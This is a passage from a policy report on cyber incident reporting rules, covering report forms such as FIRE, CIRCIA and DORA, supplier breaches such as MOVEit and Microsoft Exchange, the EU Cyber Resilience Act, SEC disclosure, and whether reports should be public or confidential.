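FIRE has a machine-readable version with rules for checking a report for inconsistencies. For example, software could reject a recovery time earlier than the start of the outage, but it could not detect that a bank had picked the wrong cause from a list. A bank can also address one FIRE report to several authorities, provided they are all at the same reporting stage.

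The FSB had less success in classifying the organisations that report. It found no existing scheme that suited every country, so it let each authority choose its own. Comparing incidents at payment firms in two countries, for example, may still require converting between classification schemes. The FSB also advises authorities that want full alignment not to add local questions.

### CIRCIA's contents and CISA's new form

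CIRCIA has no comparable field count, because the law and CISA's proposal describe what a report must cover and leave the exact questions to a web form. The statute requires an organisation to describe the attack and the effect on its operations. Where applicable, the organisation must also describe the vulnerabilities exploited, the defences it had in place, the attacker's methods and the categories of information the attacker may have accessed.

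The form that CISA released on 9 November 2026 is for voluntary reports and reports that other rules already require. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about replacing the old form, says that CIRCIA reports will have their own questions, so the new form is an uncertain guide to what CIRCIA reports must contain.

Readers would learn little from counting this form's fields either, because the portal picks questions based on earlier answers and no reporter sees them all. The form's categories of malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats resemble four of VERIS's seven kinds of action, so an analyst could probably convert the answers to VERIS.

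The new questions are partly meant to help CISA decide which reports to handle first, according to its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*. People filing reports can also identify other rules they must follow, and CISA plans to forward the reports to the relevant regulators where it has an agreement with them. Forwarding reports would save victims more time than removing a few questions.

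### How consistently do people choose the same codes?

A fixed list produces comparable data only if people who saw the same thing choose the same answer, and official lists sometimes make this hard. DORA's instructions for the field on attack techniques describe one option as data exfiltration and manipulation "excluding identity theft", but the same option appears in the list of choices as "including identity theft". Identity theft is also a separate option, so two banks could report the same theft under different options while both following the regulation.

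Some lists also lack an option for "unknown". The DORA final report requires the firm to choose one or more broad root causes from malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. The firm is supposed to have finished analysing the cause by then, but some investigations end without finding one. Analysts can allow for a missing answer, but they won't notice a guess recorded in the statistics as a finding.

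Evidence on how consistently people classify attacks comes mainly from security products. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud et al., 2024) examined 37 threats that at least two sets of detection rules covered, and found that the rule sets often gave the same threat different ATT&CK labels. Specialists wrote those rules outside an emergency, so there is little reason to expect more agreement from victims in the middle of one. But labelling a detection rule is a different task from describing an attack, and the study does not give an error rate for incident reports.

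A regulator could test its official form directly and cheaply by having 20 security teams complete it from the same written account of an attack. It could then reword any question on which the teams disagreed. There seems to be no published test of this kind for DORA's template or CISA's form.

### Fixed choices or free text

A narrative can record details that a list of categories leaves out. If the haulage company ticks "social engineering" and "data encryption" in DORA's list, an analyst cannot tell that an administrator's stolen password connected the two. The password's role may be the most useful lesson, because better protection for it might have kept the ransomware off the server. A narrative can also describe a new method not yet on any list, or explain that an engineer suspects a contractor's laptop but has not examined it. Knake and colleagues argue that cybersecurity lacks the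 reliable data needed for a coherent account of past incidents.

Free text is slow to read and easy to leave vague. A lawyer can approve three paragraphs that never mention whether the company had backups, but a yes-or-no question about backups makes the omission obvious. The model form from the Cyber Threat Alliance and Institute for Security and Technology uses fixed questions, followed by an open box for anything those questions don't cover.

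Alternatively, the agency could code the reports itself, as NASA's analysts do with pilots' reports. This saves the reporter work and lets a small trained team apply the codes consistently. If coding took half an hour per report, the 25,000 reports CISA expects each year would take 12,500 hours, the work of seven to eight full-time analysts. Software could draft the codes for them to check. But the analysts could not recover facts that the victim left out, so the agency would still need a few compulsory questions.

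Fixed choices seem best for facts a victim can observe, such as which service is down and since when. Free text is better for the order of events and suspicions. Questions about root causes can wait for the final report, as they do under DORA.

### The cost of asking for more

Agencies find it easier to add questions than to remove them. CISA received three relevant comments on its first draft of the new form. Two asked it to add questions about how prepared the victim was and which network logs it could share, and CISA agreed to both. The third asked for fewer questions, and CISA agreed only in part. It dropped a question about violations of law and policy, and let ransomware victims describe similar systems as a group instead of one by one.

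An addition to a report can be less useful than it looks, as with the preparedness question. Victims rate themselves on a four-level scale from unprepared to well prepared. CISA's examples put inconsistent backups at the second level and a dedicated response team with outside experts at the fourth, so a company with both has no obvious answer. Victims may also hesitate to tell the government that they were unprepared.

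CISA's estimates of how long a report takes vary widely. The 2025 notice gives three hours for a first report, but its total of 52,000 hours for 26,000 reporters works out at two hours each. It gives 7.5 hours for an update, more than twice as long as for a first report. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the estimate for the November form is 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. CISA has removed duplicate questions, but that alone probably does not explain a cut of three-quarters or more. Timing a sample of real reporters would show how long the form actually takes.

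A shorter form may also bring in more reports, since the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology expect organisations that don't have to report to be more willing to complete one. The FSB cut the number of items in FIRE after consulting the industry (FSB, 2025).

Detailed reports also create a security risk if the system storing them is breached. The FSB warns that FIRE reports may contain IP addresses, critical vulnerabilities and details of critical infrastructure, which would help an attacker. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data.

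CISA limits some of this risk by asking for personal information only when it is needed to understand the incident. It could apply the same principle to technical details. Other companies need to know quickly which product the attacker exploited, but few need a description of the victim's network. That description could wait until the victim has fixed the weakness.

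## Who must report when a supplier is compromised?

The victim of an attack often can't identify the flaw that let the attacker in, because the flaw is in software or a service it bought. The supplier can find the cause, while each customer sees only the harm to its own systems and data. AI developers and the companies that deploy their models differ in the same way. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the supplier, the customer or both must report.

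### MOVEit

MOVEit Transfer is a program for sending large files, such as payroll records, between organisations. On 27 May 2023, during a US holiday weekend, the criminal group Clop began using an unknown flaw in the program to copy files from customers' servers. Clop encrypted nothing, so no outage alerted the victims. On the evening of 28 May, a customer called the program's maker, Progress Software, about unusual activity. Progress found the flaw on 30 May and released a patch the next day.

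Many of the people whose data Clop stole had never dealt with Progress. PBI Research Services, for example, used MOVEit in its work for pension funds, such as checking whether members had died. Its client CalPERS, California's public pension fund, announced on 21 June that the theft affected about 769,000 members.

| Organisation | What it could find out | When it knew of the problem |
|---|---|---|
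| Progress, the software maker | The flaw and how to fix it | 30 May |
| PBI, the contractor | Which files the thieves took from its server | After Progress's warning of 31 May |
| CalPERS, the contractor's client | Which members to warn, and what the theft could mean for them | 6 June, when PBI told it |

The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million people. The number of reports depended on who filed them. The National Student Clearinghouse, which handles enrolment records, told California's attorney general about a theft that affected 890 schools. If each school had reported separately, none could have explained how the thieves got in, and an analyst who failed to link the reports would have counted 890 incidents.

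### A customer discovers Microsoft's breach

Less than three weeks after the call to Progress, Microsoft also learned from a customer of an intrusion. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of officials and industry experts, reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They used it to forge the digital passes that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof of identity, and got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts.

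The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023 because its security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which few if any other victims had bought. Victims without the log had almost no way to see the intrusion, so a law requiring customers to report would have produced few reports from them.

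The State Department contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and discovered only on 26 June that the hackers were using Microsoft's own key. British investigators followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which did not help the investigation.

Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. It told the Commerce Department on Friday 23 June that the hackers had taken data two days earlier. Logs later showed that they had first got in on 6 June. If Commerce had filed an incident report that weekend, the report would have dated the start of the intrusion 15 days too late. The department could not check for itself, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the premium licence.

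Microsoft also waited to confirm more details before contacting CISA, and CISA contacted Microsoft first. Laws and contracts limited what the company could tell the government about victims without their consent, and the FBI did not receive a list of affected accounts until 10 July. Some victims dismissed Microsoft's warnings as spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he learned about the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

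The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that American cloud providers report every suspected state-backed attack on their systems to the government, even when no law requires it. It also said they should disclose what they don't yet know and correct mistakes promptly. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation for the key's theft. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024. The most useful recommendation for customers may be that providers supply logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

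### Telling the customer

Several laws require the supplier to tell its customer, who then decides whether to report to an authority.

| Rule | Supplier's duty to its customer | Customer's own deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for companies that process personal data for others | Without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the data protection authority |
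| HIPAA, the US health privacy law, for "business associates" such as billing companies | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering a breach | 60 days after discovery, to patients |
| US banking regulators' rule, for bank service providers | As soon as possible, if an incident has disrupted services for four hours or probably will | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has a reportable incident |

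These delays can add up. European data protection authorities generally treat a customer as aware of a breach once its supplier has told it, so a customer notified after ten days still has a full 72 hours to report. Under HIPAA, a patient might wait 120 days, because the supplier has up to 60 days to tell the clinic and the clinic has up to 60 more to tell the patient. If the supplier legally acts as the clinic's agent, the clinic's 60 days start when the supplier discovers the breach.

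The banking rule requires suppliers to report what they can observe. A payment processor knows how long its service has been down but not whether the outage threatens a particular bank, so it reports the outage and the bank judges the threat.

Even Change Healthcare, the supplier, took months to find out whose data the attackers had stolen. When it disconnected its systems in February 2024, pharmacies and clinics saw at once that claims were no longer going through, but they could not tell which patients' records had been stolen. Change's owner, UnitedHealth, said in April that identifying the people affected would probably take several months. Change began notifying affected customers on 20 June, 120 days after it detected the attack.

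The US health department let clinics and insurers delegate patient notification to Change, so that one company could do it instead of thousands. Change's first breach report to the department, in July, listed 500 people affected as a placeholder. The figure later rose to about 193 million. A single report from the supplier avoids much duplication, but everyone then depends on one company's investigation.

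### Telling the government

NIS2 requires many suppliers to report to the national authority themselves, including cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT systems). When a significant incident is likely to disrupt their service, they must also tell customers where appropriate. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place similar duties on medium and large managed service providers, including notifying customers likely to be harmed.

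CIRCIA's proposed rule would instead require the customer to report when an intruder gets in through a supplier. This trigger doesn't require substantial harm, and it covers attacks through a cloud provider, managed service provider or other data host, as well as supply-chain attacks such as SolarWinds. One of CISA's examples is a tampered software update that gives an intruder access to business systems, even if nobody knows of any stolen data. On that reading, thousands of SolarWinds customers might have had to report, although the intruders later broke into only a small fraction of them.

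A supplier that is a covered entity would also have to report attacks on its own systems. But CIRCIA would not make it tell its customers about them, so the customers' 72 hours might not start until long after the supplier understood the attack. Covington advises companies to require prompt notification in their contracts with suppliers. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a small clinic usually has to accept a cloud provider's standard terms.

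Reports from both the supplier and its customers would be useful, because a supplier may be slow to admit a problem that a customer has already noticed. The supplier could describe the cause once and receive a reference number to pass on to its customers, who would report only the number and the harm they suffered. With MOVEit, 890 schools could have filed a few lines each, and an analyst would have known that they all described the same theft.

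### The Cyber Resilience Act

None of these rules is aimed at makers of software that customers run on their own servers, as most MOVEit users did. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has filled this gap since 11 September 2026 by requiring makers of "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to industrial software, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Cloud services sold on their own remain mostly under NIS2.

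Makers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. Under Article 14, an incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it puts or could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems. A software company that catches an intruder just before they tamper with an update may therefore have to report the attack even though it reached no customers.

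The duty covers products sold before September 2026, according to the software security group SAFECode. *CRA-Meldepflicht* (2026), an article on the German engineering site ingenieur.de, points out that this includes machines customers have had for years.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | EU countries where the product is available; for an incident, whether the maker suspects a malicious act |
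| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | General nature of the flaw or incident, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity, the attacker if known, and details of the fix |
| Final report on an incident | 1 month after the fuller notification | Severity, likely cause and protective measures |

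Makers file through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) explains in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the maker sends its report to the national incident response team in the country where it makes most decisions about its products' security. If it picks the wrong country, it may have to file again. The team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, and ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time.

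The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national teams may warn them instead. These warnings let customers act on what the maker knows without having to investigate the cause.

### The fear of a list of unpatched flaws

While the act was still a proposal, security experts warned that it would create a target for attackers. In October 2023, 56 of them signed an open letter, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (R Street, 2023), according to the American digital rights group EFF, which joined them. Because a flaw seldom has a patch within 24 hours, the signatories expected dozens of agencies to gain access to a live database of unpatched flaws. They feared that spies or criminals might break into it, and that the agencies might use the flaws for surveillance. They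 also argued that a skilled attacker could work out a flaw just from knowing that it exists. Civil society groups had raised the same concern in June, in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023).

The experts wanted makers to report only flaws that users could fix or guard against, within 72 hours of a patch or other protection becoming public. They also wanted a ban on using reports for spying or attacks, and an exemption for flaws exploited only by good-faith researchers. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, and the reporting articles contain no such ban. But the final duty does exclude good-faith research. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the duty applies only when a malicious actor is exploiting the flaw.

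Lawmakers also limited how far reports spread. Agencies may share information about unpatched flaws only with those who need to know. According to the European Commission's *CRA reporting*, the national team that receives a report can delay forwarding it for cybersecurity reasons, under conditions the Commission set in a regulation adopted in December 2025. In especially sensitive cases, even ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the attack.

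Suppose each of the 27 national teams and ENISA has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a particular flaw before a patch exists. The risk of a leak is 0.1% if only one team knows about the flaw, and about 2.8% if all 28 bodies do. These figures are invented and leave out a break-in at the shared website, which could expose many reports at once, but they illustrate why the power to delay forwarding matters.

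The dispute makes little difference for a flaw with a quick fix. Progress found the MOVEit flaw on 30 May and released a patch on 31 May. If the act had applied and its deadline had run from that discovery, the early warning would have been due on 31 May, while the experts' proposal would have made the report due on 3 June. Clop had started stealing files days before either date.

Whether to report a flaw before a patch is ready matters more if the patch takes a month. Authorities that know about the flaw could urge users to disconnect the product, but telling them means more people know about a weakness that most attackers have not yet found. The early warning does not have to include technical details, and leaving them out reduces this risk but does not remove it. A short first notice sent to few recipients seems better than waiting for the patch, because at least one attacker is already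 using the flaw and users may be able to protect themselves before the patch arrives.

### The first three months

The day before the new duty began, the German digital industry association Bitkom reported in a press release, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), that only three in ten companies were prepared for it.

*CRA-Meldepflicht* notes that companies must also decide when a tip becomes a reportable event. In the MOVEit case, counting from the customer's call instead of the discovery of the flaw would have moved the early warning deadline from 31 May to 29 May, when Progress did not yet know what was wrong.

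According to Markovic, makers must enter each report by hand in the first version of ENISA's website, because their own software cannot submit it. The site is only in English and will not accept voluntary reports, including those of near misses, until later. Organisations that support open-source software will have to report from December 2027.

The Digital Omnibus would let organisations file reports under several EU laws in one place, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that the different thresholds and deadlines would remain.

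heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported on 1 December that the German government's first assessment had found the reporting process working, but problems with testing bodies and capacity. This is little evidence on whether the reports help anyone. ENISA must use the reports to analyse trends every two years for a group of national and EU officials, but the first analysis is not due until September 2028.

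## Should reports be public or confidential?

Makers of digital products report actively exploited flaws to EU authorities confidentially, while companies listed in the United States must disclose material incidents publicly. Confidential reports can leave customers and investors uninformed, but public ones give companies good reason to say as little as possible.

### What publicity does and what it costs

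Public reports let people protect themselves. Patients can watch their bank accounts, business customers can change shared passwords, and investors can reconsider what a company is worth.

Publicity can also give a company a financial reason to prevent harm to others. Suppose a security upgrade costs $300,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. A breach would cost the company $1 million and its customers $5 million. The upgrade saves the company an expected $100,000 a year and its customers $500,000. The combined saving exceeds the upgrade's price, but the company's share does not. If news of a breach would also cost the company $3 million in lost business, its own expected saving rises to $400,000 and it buys the upgrade. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, makes this argument for telling customers about breaches.

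The same $3 million is also a reason to hide a breach. Confidentiality weakens that reason and lets an engineer explain which defence failed without teaching other criminals how to get past it. It may also keep intruders who are still inside a network from learning that the victim has noticed them. But the attackers already know what they stole, so hiding the theft itself mostly keeps customers and investors uninformed.

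### Breach laws and identity theft

American states adopted breach notification laws in different years, so researchers could measure the laws' effect. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumers' identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compared changes in states that had a law with those in states that did not yet have one, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier.

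The true effect could be larger. A company that must notify its Californian customers may well notify everyone else, which also helps people in states without a law. Notified customers may also be more likely to notice identity theft and complain about it, which makes the law look less effective. But the true effect could also be smaller, because some states may have introduced other measures against identity theft at about the same time, and the estimate could include their effects.

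An average also hides differences between the laws. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, who separates the laws by features such as whether companies must tell regulators, who can sue, and how likely harm must be before a company must notify anyone. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) points out that breach laws are supposed to work mainly by threatening a company's reputation and sales, and calls their effectiveness "far from settled."

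These studies support telling the people whose data is at risk. They are weaker evidence for publishing incident reports, because a company can write to its customers without publishing anything, and a customer can freeze a credit file without knowing how the attacker got in. They also provide little evidence about attacks that stop a power station but expose no personal data.

### What investors do with the news

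If publicity punishes companies for neglecting security, their share prices should fall when they disclose attacks. Researchers test this with event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movement.

*The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a smaller average fall of about 0.6%. For a company worth $10 billion, these losses would be $210 million and $60 million, though some companies lose nothing.

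*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one. The researchers conclude that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. But part of the larger fall may be investors' reaction to the concealment, and outsiders may be more likely to discover severe attacks. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on companies to disclose bad news voluntarily.

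Too few companies have filed under SEC Item 1.05 to measure precisely how a filing affects share prices. Suppose a company's share price typically moves 2.5 percentage points more or less than the market in a day. The average across the 48 companies that had filed by June 2026 would then be uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, so researchers could not distinguish a fall of 0.6% from chance. Investors may also have heard the news before the filing, especially if customers could see an outage.

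The content of the filings may matter more than how prices react. Only about a third of the first 26 filers identified a material effect. The rest told investors that an attack had happened but gave them little information to judge its cost.

### A ransomware group complains to the SEC

Criminals invoked the SEC's disclosure rule before companies had to follow it. In November 2023, the ransomware group ALPHV (also known as BlackCat) said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, a Californian company that sells lending software to financial institutions. According to Debevoise's *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023), the group reportedly broke in on 7 November and demanded payment to keep the data private. It then filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC, accusing the company of failing to disclose the attack. ALPHV made the complaint public, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Group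 Files SEC Complaint Over Victim’s Failure to Disclose Data Breach*.

The complaint was legally wrong because companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 until 18 December, and a break-in alone would not have started the deadline. MeridianLink said it had contained the attack and found no evidence of access to its main customer platforms.

The complaint made more sense as a way to apply pressure. It took ALPHV almost no effort and drew attention to a victim that was refusing to pay. A disclosure rule lets criminals threaten to report a company to the regulator as well as publish its data.

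The same rule also gives companies less reason to pay attackers for silence, since they must disclose a serious attack within days anyway. They may still pay to keep the stolen files private. The threat of a complaint works best against companies that are late with a required disclosure. Complaints like ALPHV's are therefore a reason for the SEC to treat tips from attackers with suspicion, but only a weak reason to abolish disclosure.

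### Delaying disclosure for national security

Item 1.05 allows a company to delay its filing if the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Under guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023), the company should contact the FBI immediately and explain briefly why it believes disclosure would be dangerous. The danger must come from the disclosure, so the severity of an attack is not enough on its own to justify a delay.

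An attack through a flaw with no known remedy could qualify, because the filing might alert other criminals to the flaw. So could an attack on systems that hold sensitive government information. A government agency may also ask for a delay, for example to protect an operation against the attackers.

The Attorney General must decide before the filing is due, so the company, the FBI and the Justice Department have four business days in total. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days for national security, but not for public safety alone. The maximum is 120 days unless the SEC grants more time.

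AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied customers' call records. It later found that the stolen files covered calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers over about six months of 2022, though not their content. The Justice Department approved delays in public disclosure on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T filed its disclosure on 12 July, 12 weeks after it first heard of the theft. The delays gave investigators time to pursue the hackers, but for most of those weeks customers did not know that someone had a record of whom they called.

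No exact count of these delays seems to be public. Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, discussed them at a Wall Street Journal conference in June 2024, and the newspaper reported that companies had used the provision "several times" in its first six months. Without the number of requests and refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the test is too strict.

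SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking trade groups, argues that the process for delaying disclosure is narrower than the delays most state breach laws allow for police investigations. It adds that the process takes staff away from containing the attack, and that a government shutdown could leave too few officials to decide in time. Smaller companies are likely to find the process hardest, since they may have nobody who already knows whom to contact at the FBI.

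### The petition to rescind Item 1.05

The same five groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, had asked the SEC to abolish Item 1.05 in SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), filed on 22 May 2025. The title of SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025) summarizes their case. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already expressed the same concerns, according to DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC’s Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025).

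The groups argue mainly that a public filing shortens the time agencies have to assess a threat and warn others before attackers learn they have been detected. Banks already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements, which exist to help the government and industry coordinate their defences.

How long CISA has to warn other companies before the public filing depends on when the company judges the incident material. In the earlier example of the payments company, CISA would receive the report a week before investors learned anything. But if a company discovers an attack on Monday morning and judges it material that day, the CIRCIA report would be due on Thursday morning and the SEC filing on Friday, leaving CISA little more than a day.

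The SEC limits the danger by letting companies leave out technical details whose disclosure would hinder their response. UnitedHealth's first filing on the Change Healthcare attack, for example, disclosed the outage but not how the attackers got in. Other criminals can still learn from any filing, however it is worded, that the company is under strain.

SIFMA also notes that since the SEC's advice of May 2024, cyber filings under Item 8.01, the voluntary heading, have risen to about 50, while filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025. The groups conclude that companies will inform investors without a special rule. However, much of the change may be due to companies following the SEC's advice, and those that file voluntarily know that a compulsory filing may follow. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what they would do without Item 1.05, and the evidence of withheld attacks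 suggests that some would say nothing.

The groups reply that general securities law would still forbid misleading statements and require companies to disclose material information in their regular reports. Investors would then often learn of an attack weeks or months later, in a quarterly or annual report. The later account might be more accurate, but anyone who bought shares in the meantime would not have known about the attack.

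The SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page lists the request but shows no decision. In January 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced a review of Regulation S-K, the main rules on what companies disclose. Dunshee (2026), in *Reg S-K Modernization*, reports that Uyeda wants to reconsider the cyber disclosures and thinks some rules may be "shaming" companies into changing their practices. Uyeda's example was Item 106 (the required annual description of how a company manages cyber risk), not Item 1.05.

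The SEC planned to propose several disclosure reforms in October, according to Cleary Gottlieb's (2026) summary of its agenda. In November the SEC published one of them, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which does not list Item 106 among the rules it would amend. Item 1.05 remained in force in early December 2026.

### How the law keeps reports confidential

A government promise of secrecy is worth little if a journalist or competitor can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. American law offers three main ways to withhold an incident report:

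| Protection | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA's FOIA exemption | Reports filed under CIRCIA | The reporting duty has not begun |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme | Infrastructure information that a company volunteers and asks the government to protect | It does not cover information the Department of Homeland Security obtains by compulsion |
| FOIA's exemption for commercial information | Confidential commercial or financial information held by any federal agency | The agency must justify withholding each part, and state laws may still require disclosure of state records |

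CIRCIA gives the strongest protection. The statute exempts reports from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws, so CISA does not have to show that releasing a particular report would harm anyone. A journalist also cannot get around the exemption by asking a state agency that has received a copy. Journalists can still investigate the attack by other means, such as interviewing staff or asking a city how long its water system was down. California has a similar exemption for reports of AI incidents.

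The PCII programme dates from the Homeland Security Act of 2002. A company sends information with a statement asking for protection, and officials check that it qualifies. A federal employee who knowingly discloses protected information without permission can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Mascellino notes that organisations that voluntarily report incidents to CISA can already use the programme.

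Other agencies often rely on FOIA's fourth exemption, which covers confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from food stamps, which help poor households buy food. For decades, lower courts had allowed agencies to withhold commercial information only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information.

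The Court rejected the competitive harm test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The Court did not decide whether that promise is always necessary.

A company that wants to keep an incident report secret therefore no longer has to explain how a competitor would benefit from reading it. It still has to show that the report contains commercial information that it keeps private, which would be difficult for an outage it has already announced. A 2016 amendment to FOIA also requires agencies to release a record unless they foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. Judges disagree about whether the loss of confidentiality is enough harm by itself.

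### Objections to secrecy

Press and transparency groups object that such exemptions let companies decide what the public may know. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press backed the *Argus Leader* in the Supreme Court. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, argued that FOIA exists to give people information they cannot get elsewhere, so a company's habit of keeping something secret should not be enough to justify withholding it. He would have allowed withholding only if disclosure would cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

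The 2002 law provoked a similar dispute. Senator Patrick Leahy, a long-standing defender of FOIA, called the law's protection for infrastructure information the most severe weakening of FOIA in its history. Critics feared that a company could hide evidence of a safety hazard by sending it to the Department of Homeland Security. The law partly addresses this concern by allowing other agencies to obtain the same facts independently and release them under their own rules. But residents who do not know about the hazard are unlikely to ask the right agency.

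Confidentiality can also cover more than the technical details that justified it. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 breaches of its security standards without naming the electricity company, which journalists soon identified as Duke Energy. Later that year, NERC and the federal energy regulator proposed publishing violators' names while keeping the details confidential. They dropped the idea in 2020 and decided to keep such filings entirely confidential, because even a name might help an attacker.

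The objection is strongest for public bodies and monopolies. A household can leave a careless bank but usually not a careless water utility, so the utility loses few customers when people learn of an attack. Voters, journalists and local politicians can still press it to do better, but only if they know about the attack. Naming the utility might help attackers looking for weak targets, but this danger should shrink once the utility has fixed the weakness. It is therefore a better reason to delay naming the utility than to keep its name secret permanently.

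### A store of secrets is a target

A legal exemption from disclosure can block a journalist's request for reports, but it does not keep hackers out, as the January 2024 intrusion at CISA showed. The intruders entered the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' accounts of their dangerous materials, weaknesses and security plans. It also held personal details of people whom the plants had submitted for checks against terrorist watch lists.

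The intruders got in through remote-access equipment made by Ivanti and had access to it on 23–26 January. On 19 January, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same Ivanti products. CISA found no sign of theft and said it had encrypted the data, but it could not rule out access, so in June, five months later, it notified the plants and asked them to contact the people affected.

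Congress had let the law behind the chemical programme expire in July 2023, so plants no longer had to submit anything. Six months later, their old submissions were still exposed to an intruder. An agency could reduce this risk by deleting network diagrams and passwords as soon as it has finished with them, while keeping the date, sector and type of attack for its statistics. It could also store victims' names separately from the technical details, so that a thief would need to break into two systems to match them.

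### Publishing later, or without names

Lawmakers can let an authority publish some facts from a report and keep others confidential. Customers need to know which service is down and what data the attackers took, and the authority can publish this without revealing the firewall settings. NIS2 lets national authorities inform the public about an incident, or require the organisation to do so, when public awareness is necessary to prevent or deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest. The authority must consult the organisation first.

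Delaying publication works when a report loses its value to attackers faster than to everyone else. As an invented example, suppose the value to attackers halves every 30 days as victims fix their systems, while the value to researchers halves every year. After 180 days, less than 2% of the value to attackers remains, but about 71% of the value to researchers does. A flaw in equipment that owners seldom replace would stay dangerous much longer. A law could therefore require publication after six months unless the agency shows that a particular detail still needs protection. Investors and people whose data has been stolen cannot wait that long, so they would still need separate notices.

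Aggregated publication gives totals instead of individual cases. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish quarterly reports with anonymised findings and recommendations. Under DORA, the EU's financial supervisory authorities must publish anonymised, aggregated information on major incidents every year. NIS2 requires each country to send ENISA an anonymised summary every three months. These totals can show whether ransomware is becoming more common or which sectors suffer most, but they don't put pressure on individual careless companies, because nobody outside the agency knows which ones they are.

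Individual cases published without names, like the pilots' reports in NASA's public database, can teach more than totals, but the details that make a case useful may also identify the victim. Totals can sometimes identify a victim too. Suppose an agency reports 40 incidents in a quarter, including 22 at water utilities and 17 at electricity companies, but withholds the figure for dams, the only other sector in the table, because it is small. Readers can subtract to find that there was one. If a local newspaper reported that quarter that a dam's control room had lost its computers, they also know whose incident it was. The agency could instead publish a combined figure of 23 for dams and water utilities, which hides the dam incident but makes it harder to see whether attacks on dams are increasing.

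## Can a report be used against the organisation that files it?

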